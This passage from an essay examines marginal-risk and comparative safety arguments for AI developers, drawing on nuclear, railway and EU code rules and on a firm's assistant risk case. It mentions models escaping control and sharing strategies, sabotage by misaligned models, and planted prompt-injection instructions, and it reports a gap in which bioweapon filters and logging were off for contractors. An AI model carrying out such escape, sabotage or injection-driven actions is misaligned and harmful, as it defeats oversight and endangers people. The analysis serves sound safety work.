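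Williams and colleagues expect the argument to fail for loss of control too. The existence of one poorly guarded model doesn't make a second less likely to escape its developer's control. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 per cent. The combined risk could be greater still if escaped models exchanged code or strategies, though this is speculative because nobody has yet had to deal with such systems.

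The company clauses are best suited to misuse by well-informed attackers, but the companies' frameworks also cover other risks. Anthropic's policy, for instance, includes sabotage by misaligned models among its main threats. A company that relied on marginal arguments would need a separate one for each kind of risk.

### Asbestos and the question of blame

Williams and colleagues illustrate the legal problem with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer.

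Each mining company can truthfully say that its own negligence made no difference, because the other four exposures would still have made the worker ill. The marginal risk from each mine is therefore zero, even though the mines together caused the disease. Preventing it would have required at least four of the five companies to protect the worker.

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. When several companies contribute to a worker's harm, this test can excuse all of them, so some jurisdictions set it aside and hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers. Meta's threshold resembles the but-for test because it depends on whether a scenario would occur without one particular model.

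The comparison with AI is imperfect because asbestos exposure accumulates in one person's body, whereas a criminal may need only one model. The comparison fits better when several models contribute to a single harm, such as the creation and spread of sexual images made without someone's consent. Williams and colleagues don't attempt a full legal analysis, but they also warn that a company that lowers its safeguards will find it hard to claim later that it couldn't have foreseen a risk it once protected users against.

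### Three developers

The online essay *marginal risk is bs* objects to asking how much risk another dangerous system would add. A calculation shows why the answer can be misleading.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three developers are building powerful AI. Two are careless, and each has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. The third is careful and has a 15 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

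1 − (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.85) = 0.864

The careful developer considers weakening its safeguards, which would raise its own chance of causing a catastrophe from 15 to 33 per cent. The total would become

1 − (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.67) = 0.893

So the developer can more than double its own risk and report that the total has risen only from 86.4 to 89.3 per cent. The increase looks small because the industry as a whole already makes a catastrophe so likely, and the worse that baseline is, the smaller a developer's added risk appears.

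The discount also leaves some of the risk out of every developer's account. Before anyone weakens a safeguard, removing the careful developer would lower the total risk by 2.4 percentage points, and removing either careless one would lower it by 20.4. These three marginal risks add up to 43.2 points, so a reader who added together honest marginal risk reports from all three developers would count exactly half the total.

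The same figures show what different decisions could achieve:

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful developer weakens its safeguards | 89.3% |
| All three continue as they are | 86.4% |
| The careful developer stops alone | 84.0% |
| All three become as safe as the careful developer | 38.6% |
| All three stop | 0% |

A marginal risk analysis compares only the first three rows, the options a single developer can choose between. They differ by about five points, so the developer may well conclude that its decision hardly matters. No developer acting alone can achieve the large reductions in the last two rows.

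The marginal calculation is still correct if the two careless developers will carry on regardless. In that case, 2.4 points is the right estimate of how much the careful developer would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by stopping. That is a large reduction, and being small compared with 84 per cent is a poor reason to dismiss it. The essay's complaint goes too far if it means that a developer should ignore what others are doing, because a developer needs the comparison to predict the effect of its own decision. The developer makes a mistake if it treats a small difference as permission to go ahead, or assumes that its rivals' behaviour can't change.

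### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main defence of its 2026 policy addresses this last point by describing AI safety as a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on every developer's choices and no single company can secure a good outcome alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence policy. Anthropic concludes that a pause by one company could make the world less safe.

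The calculation above gives this argument some support. When the careful developer stops, the total risk falls from 86.4 to 84.0 per cent only if the other developers' risks stay the same. Suppose the others lose a source of safety research and a good example, and each careless developer's risk rises from 60 to 64 per cent as a result. The total is then 87.0 per cent, slightly higher than if the careful developer had continued.

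But if a pause persuaded just one of the careless developers to become as safe as the careful one, the total would fall to 66 per cent. The defence therefore depends on how competitors would respond, and Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of this.

Competitors sometimes slow down. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. An AI analyst told Axios that if others slowed down and Anthropic didn't commit to pausing internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Competitors could then see Anthropic as the company that made it unsafe to pause, though each developer may sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

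The defence also doesn't justify everything the 2024 and 2025 clauses allowed. It is an argument for staying at the frontier, which a company can do with strong safeguards. To justify weaker ones, a company would have to show that keeping its present safeguards would make it fall behind. This might be true of very strict security, which can slow down research. It is much less plausible for a filter that blocks a small number of dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues point out that strong safeguards can even help a company compete, because they attract customers and staff and prepare the company for future regulation.

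Anthropic seems to accept this distinction in its current policy. The company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, and it uses marginal risk mainly to decide whether to proceed with development or deployment. This use of the argument is narrower and easier to defend than the one in the clause it replaced, but it covers more consequential decisions.

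### What joint pacing would change

If developers agreed to slow down together, as several 2026 proposals suggested, a company could no longer treat its rivals' behaviour as a fixed part of the baseline. In the three-developer example, it would choose among all five rows of the table instead of three.

Anthropic has already made some commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to models capable enough to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

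| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |

Anthropic also commits more generally to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This reverses the logic of the 2025 clauses, since a competitor's better safeguards now raise Anthropic's standard.

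These commitments are weak because they require evidence that Anthropic may not have. The first requires "clear evidence" that Anthropic is ahead, and the second requires "strong evidence" about every competitor that has built such a model or soon will. A single secretive competitor could therefore prevent the second from ever taking effect. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation applies.

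An agreement that includes outside inspection could supply much of the information needed to compare risk across companies. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. An inspector with access to several companies could compare their models and safeguards directly, which would solve most of the problems in the first two steps that Williams and colleagues describe. The inspector could also add up the risk across companies and identify any that their marginal risk reports all leave out.

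Inspection would help less with developers outside the agreement, or with open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Those would remain in the baseline, and members would still have to decide how far to relax their own safeguards because of them. They could reasonably relax security for a model that matched one already publicly available, but not the protections for their own users, who would gain nothing from someone else's product being worse.

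The members would also need to agree on an acceptable level of risk, as well as on equal treatment. In the example, raising all three developers to the standard of the careful one cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than half. The remaining chance is still 38.6 per cent, even though every developer could then show that it was no worse than its competitors.

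## What a sound comparative safety argument must show

Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and advanced AI models all accept some comparative safety arguments, but they limit what a company may compare itself with and how much risk it may add.

### Small increases at nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant needs permission for many changes to the plant, and some of those changes add risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how an operator can justify them. Its main measure is core damage frequency, which is how often one would expect an accident to severely damage a reactor's fuel. The commission (NRC) sorts changes into three bands:

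| Increase, in core damage accidents per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | It will consider the change without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | It will consider the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | It would not normally consider the change |

If a plant's total appears to be well above 100, the operator should concentrate on reducing it, even when the proposed increase is in the lowest band. The limits are ten times as strict for accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The NRC treats all these boundaries as approximate and examines a change more closely when it falls near one.

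Suppose an operator wants to test some valves less often, which would add 3 accidents per million reactor-years. The NRC would consider the change at a plant with a total of 40 accidents per million reactor-years, but not at one with a total of 120. A rule based on percentage increases would favour the more dangerous plant, because the change raises its risk by only 2.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent at the safer plant.

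The second operator might try to split the change into four, each adding 0.75. Under the guide, operators should therefore track cumulative risk. An operator's risk model should already include past changes, and each application should list any that the model still omits. The first plant could make 20 changes of the original size before its total reached 100. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one has no such limit on its total risk.

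An operator can also combine several changes so that a reduction in risk in one place offsets an increase in another. But the combination should not create significant new accident sequences, and a lower risk from rare events such as earthquakes can't offset a higher risk from fairly common ones. An operator that later modifies part of an approved combination has to check whether the rest is still acceptable. The NRC warns that a ranking of components by importance covers them only one at a time and doesn't necessarily show how much a change will alter the risk. The security team's ranking of the mailbox above the assistant has the same two weaknesses.

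Besides meeting the numerical limits, the operator has to preserve safety margins and several layers of protection, and monitor the equipment after the change. The NRC says it could in theory have let operators remove every measure beyond the minimum needed for adequate protection. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing.

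The limits apply to each reactor, so they don't cap the risk from the whole industry. If 100 reactors each had a total core damage frequency of 100 per million years, the industry could expect a core damage accident about once a century. The rules for smaller changes may also loosen. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a proposal to let operators use numerical results to show that a change causes "no more than a minimal increase" in accident frequency. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

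### "Globally at least as good" on the railways

Under European railway rules, a designer can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or estimating the risk directly (van Veen, 2014, *Is it safe enough?*). Global Railway Review links the comparison method to the French principle "globally at least as good". Van Veen points out that the rules assume the existing railway is safe, which is reasonable in Western Europe, where serious accidents are rare.

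French law now uses the phrase "globally at least equivalent" for metros, trams and similar systems. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for such transport, explains which trade-offs "globally" permits:

| Proposed trade-off | Permitted? |
|---|---|
| A weaker structural feature for a stronger one elsewhere | Yes, with justification |
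| A weaker structural feature for stricter maintenance or operating rules | Yes, with justification |
| A higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires for fewer accidents to individuals, such as pedestrians | No |
| A less safe tram for the lives saved when people stop driving | No |

The last restriction excludes a real benefit, since a new tram line may well prevent road deaths. STRMTG excludes it because counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Driving is dangerous enough that a fairly unsafe tram could still compare well with it.

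The guide also requires the reference system to have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must do a similar job under similar conditions, so a designer compares a metro with another metro. The designer must identify every difference between the two systems and account for any improvement in good practice since the older one was built. Matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough. By contrast, the 510(k) route for medical devices let a hip implant reach patients even though its chain of predicate devices led back to designs that surgeons had abandoned.

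### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies this kind of comparison to general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. A provider can classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks.

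This classification reduces the provider's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that the provider no longer needs independent outside evaluators for the model. The provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

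1. It was on the market before the code appeared, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
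2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in their tools or safeguards, would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

A provider that is unsure about the reference model or the measurements must leave a wide enough safety margin. The code also covers cases where a reference model later loses its status.

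The second condition on the reference model makes it hard to cite a rival's model. The code presumes that a provider knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A company rarely has that information about a competitor's closed model, so the rule is much easier to use when comparing a company's own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

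The first condition is weaker because a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment, much as a medical device from before 1976 can serve as a predicate. For newer models, the full assessment should at least prevent long chains of comparisons in which nobody examined any model thoroughly.

The benchmark test also compares one version of one model with one version of another. The code separately lists interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk, so a careful provider should consider combinations of models when it looks for new ways models could cause harm. But two models with identical scores could differ greatly in what they add when combined with a third.

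### Assumptions and guarantees

One way to deal with combinations is to record each part's assumptions and guarantees. A guarantee counts only when another part's guarantee, or evidence about the surroundings, supports every assumption behind it. Here is a short version for the firm's two limited assistants:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mail host | Only the firm's administrators can change its settings | The mail assistant sees one message per session and can't contact anything else |
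| Mail assistant | The host enforces those limits | A planted instruction can affect only the summary of its own message |
| File assistant | No mail enters its sessions, and only a manager can widen an employee's access | It opens only files that the employee may open, and it sends nothing out |

Suppose the firm now adds the helpdesk agent, which can give employees access to shared folders. Nobody has altered the file assistant, but the assumption that only a manager can widen access is now false. The guarantee that the assistant opens only permitted files still sounds true, but someone with a stolen account can now persuade the agent to permit more of them. The team therefore has to reopen its claim about what a stolen account can reach, and then every claim that relied on it, including the estimate of total risk.

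The table can also expose circular arguments. If the mail filter's team assumes that the assistant ignores planted instructions, and the assistant's team assumes that the filter removes them, both teams can write a valid argument even though neither the filter nor the assistant stops an attack.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to AI. Its balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety case links separate arguments about ethics, the wider system, models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models. In a hospital, for example, doctors may claim that an AI system won't recommend a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient who already has high blood pressure. That claim depends partly on whether the developers penalised such recommendations in training, so the medical and technical arguments have to refer to each other.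 The researchers object that most work on safety cases for the most capable models considers a model's abilities apart from any particular use. By their reasoning, the firm could use its supplier's safety case as part of its own, but would still have to assess the assistants in its own network.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the current approach to AI safety cases, including the proposals by Buhl and colleagues. They argue that many of these cases justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe covers how engineers reduced its dangers throughout its design, and testing is only one part of it. The three researchers want an AI safety case to begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use. They also criticise a proposal for separate cases for stages such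 as pretraining, because they think separate cases would hide how one stage affects another.

Their criticism allows for assessing parts separately, but someone must also be responsible for the argument about the whole. They may understate how much AI developers can learn from tests, since a large model's behaviour is hard to predict from its design. The older practice is also open to question. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and say that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

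### A route missing from the list

All these arguments depend on a complete list of ways to reach the system. A gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows what can go wrong when the list omits one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms outside contractors use to rate and test Anthropic's models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. A single setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking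 and the logging, so a search of the logs would have found no misuse even if there had been some.

Anthropic later had an AI model read everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these platforms. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but it now thinks other, similar gaps are more likely to exist.

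In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the change applies to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

With invented figures, suppose filters cut the chance of serious misuse through a public chatbot from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent a year. The developer has forgotten a route without filters, which has a 5 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the total is

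1 − (0.999 × 0.95) = 0.051

or about 51 times the figure in the safety case. Better filters on the chatbot would hardly change it.

Comparing the new model with the previous one would not solve the problem. Unknown risks cancel out only if they are the same for both models, and an unfiltered route to a more capable model is more dangerous. Tests of both models behind the same filters could find no difference even though the new one gives contractors with unfiltered access far more help.

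To look for missing routes, the firm can start from its confidential files and list the people, programs and suppliers that can reach them. A product diagram is a poor starting point because it usually leaves out test accounts and support staff. The firm can then send a harmless marked request through each route and check that the safeguards block it and the logs record it. This check on the contractor platforms would probably have revealed both failures.

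### The firm's case, rewritten

The security team's first argument relied on phishing being easier. A better case for the two limited assistants starts with a dated baseline. On 1 December 2026, without either assistant, the firm expects to lose £200,000 a year to attacks. The board considers this tolerable and sets a risk budget, which caps the total expected loss at £210,000 a year. The firm counts every increase against this cap, and no single change may add more than £5,000.

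The team lists the routes that the assistants open or make worse, again with invented figures:

| Route | Added chance per year | Harm | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction produces a misleading summary, and an employee pays a fraudster | 1% | £100,000 | £1,000 |
| An instruction in a supplier's document distorts an answer about other files | 2% | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| Someone with a stolen account uses the file assistant to find valuable files before the firm notices | 1% | £100,000 | £1,000 |
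| Someone uses the host's support access to run an assistant without its limits | 0.1% | £1,000,000 | £1,000 |

The expected total is £204,000, which is within the budget. But suppose the team thinks the chances could be three times as high. The assistants would then add £12,000 and exceed both limits.

The NRC expects operators to introduce a change more slowly when they are less certain of its effects, and the firm can do the same. If only a tenth of the staff use the assistants at first, the risk from the first three routes should fall to about a tenth, while the risk from the support route stays the same. On the pessimistic figures, the trial adds £900 from the first three routes and £3,000 from the support route, and the total of £3,900 fits the budget. The team can use the results to narrow its estimates before it extends the trial.

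The third route shows why the team shouldn't claim perfect substitution. A thief with a stolen account could already read the same files, so the file assistant gives the thief no new access. But it saves the thief time, which breaks the condition that an attack through the new component must take at least as much effort as one without it. The team therefore counts £1,000 for that route instead of zero.

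The complete case makes six claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline:** the firm expected to lose £200,000 a year on 1 December 2026 | Recent incident records, test results and insurance data | Newer records that show a different level or a different main route |
| **Routes:** the list is complete | Lists of accounts, connections and suppliers, with a marked request sent through each route | One unlisted route, or a setting that turns off a safeguard |
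| **Reach:** neither assistant can send data out or change anything | Tests that assume the model obeys every planted instruction | One successful attempt to do either |
| **Substitution:** a stranger gains little from a summary beyond what the email already offers | A trial in which some employees read summaries and others read the original messages | Employees who read summaries fall for clearly more frauds |
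| **Chains:** no path through the assistants adds more than the estimates allow | An attack graph, and a search by people and AI models on a copy of the network, with its date and budget | A new path, or a known path that has become cheap enough to use |
| **Total:** expected losses stay within the budget | A range for every route, added to all earlier changes | A plausible range that crosses either limit |

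A reviewer who doubts the case can challenge a specific row. In the original version, the reviewer could only agree or disagree that phishing was easier.

The firm also has to decide in advance which events void a claim:

| Event | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| The firm fixes the old weakness, for example by requiring physical keys for every login | Baseline, substitution, chains and total |
| Someone gives either assistant a tool, a memory or a new connection | Routes, reach, substitution, chains and total |
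| The firm adds another AI agent | Routes, chains and total, plus any claim whose assumptions the agent breaks |
| The host replaces the language model | Substitution and total |
| The firm or its host discovers an unlisted route | Routes, reach, chains and total |
| Twelve months pass | All six |

Once the old weakness is fixed, the team can no longer defend the assistants by pointing to it. The firm doesn't necessarily have to remove them, since their £4,000 may still fit the budget. Replacing the language model doesn't affect the reach claim, because the tests already assumed the worst possible model. If the team had relied on one model's resistance to planted instructions, it would have to retest that resistance with every update.

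Each event needs someone who will notice it. The team can require its approval before anyone adds a connection, but it may never learn that the host has replaced the model unless the contract requires the host to report it.

### Working without a core damage frequency

AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency, which seriously hinders copying the nuclear rules. The EU code leaves each provider to define its own criteria for acceptable risk. Van Veen describes how this causes problems in the coloured charts that many companies use to classify risks. Each company chooses its own boundaries, so the same risk can be unacceptable in one organisation and merely worth reducing in another. The firm's £210,000 limit has this weakness too, since the board could raise it.

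The nuclear measure is also less reliable than it looks. The NRC uses core damage, an intermediate event, as a substitute for the risk of fatal cancer because core damage is easier to estimate. The NRC admits that risk models leave out some factors, such as how well an organisation runs, and that it may be impossible to tell how much difference this makes. It is still developing its measures, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

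AI developers could also count an intermediate event, such as an outsider obtaining a full answer to a forbidden request, in tests and in use. The count wouldn't show how many of these events led to harm. Regulators would also need to agree on which event to count, or each developer would choose one that suited its product.

A safety comparison can be strict without using numbers, as in railway regulation. STRMTG considers a purely numerical argument inappropriate for a whole transport system because too many factors interact. Instead, it sets conditions for the reference system and forbids certain trade-offs. An AI regulator could do both now, for example by refusing to let a developer offset a higher risk of mass casualties with fewer minor frauds.

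A full case costs money, and a small firm may reasonably ask whether it needs one to summarise emails. The NRC accepts a simple upper estimate when the risk from a change is clearly far below the limits. The same approach would suit the mail assistant, since a misleading summary is almost the only risk to analyse in that design. The original assistant, which could search files and send mail, would need the whole table. A firm that can't afford the full case can still choose the more limited design.
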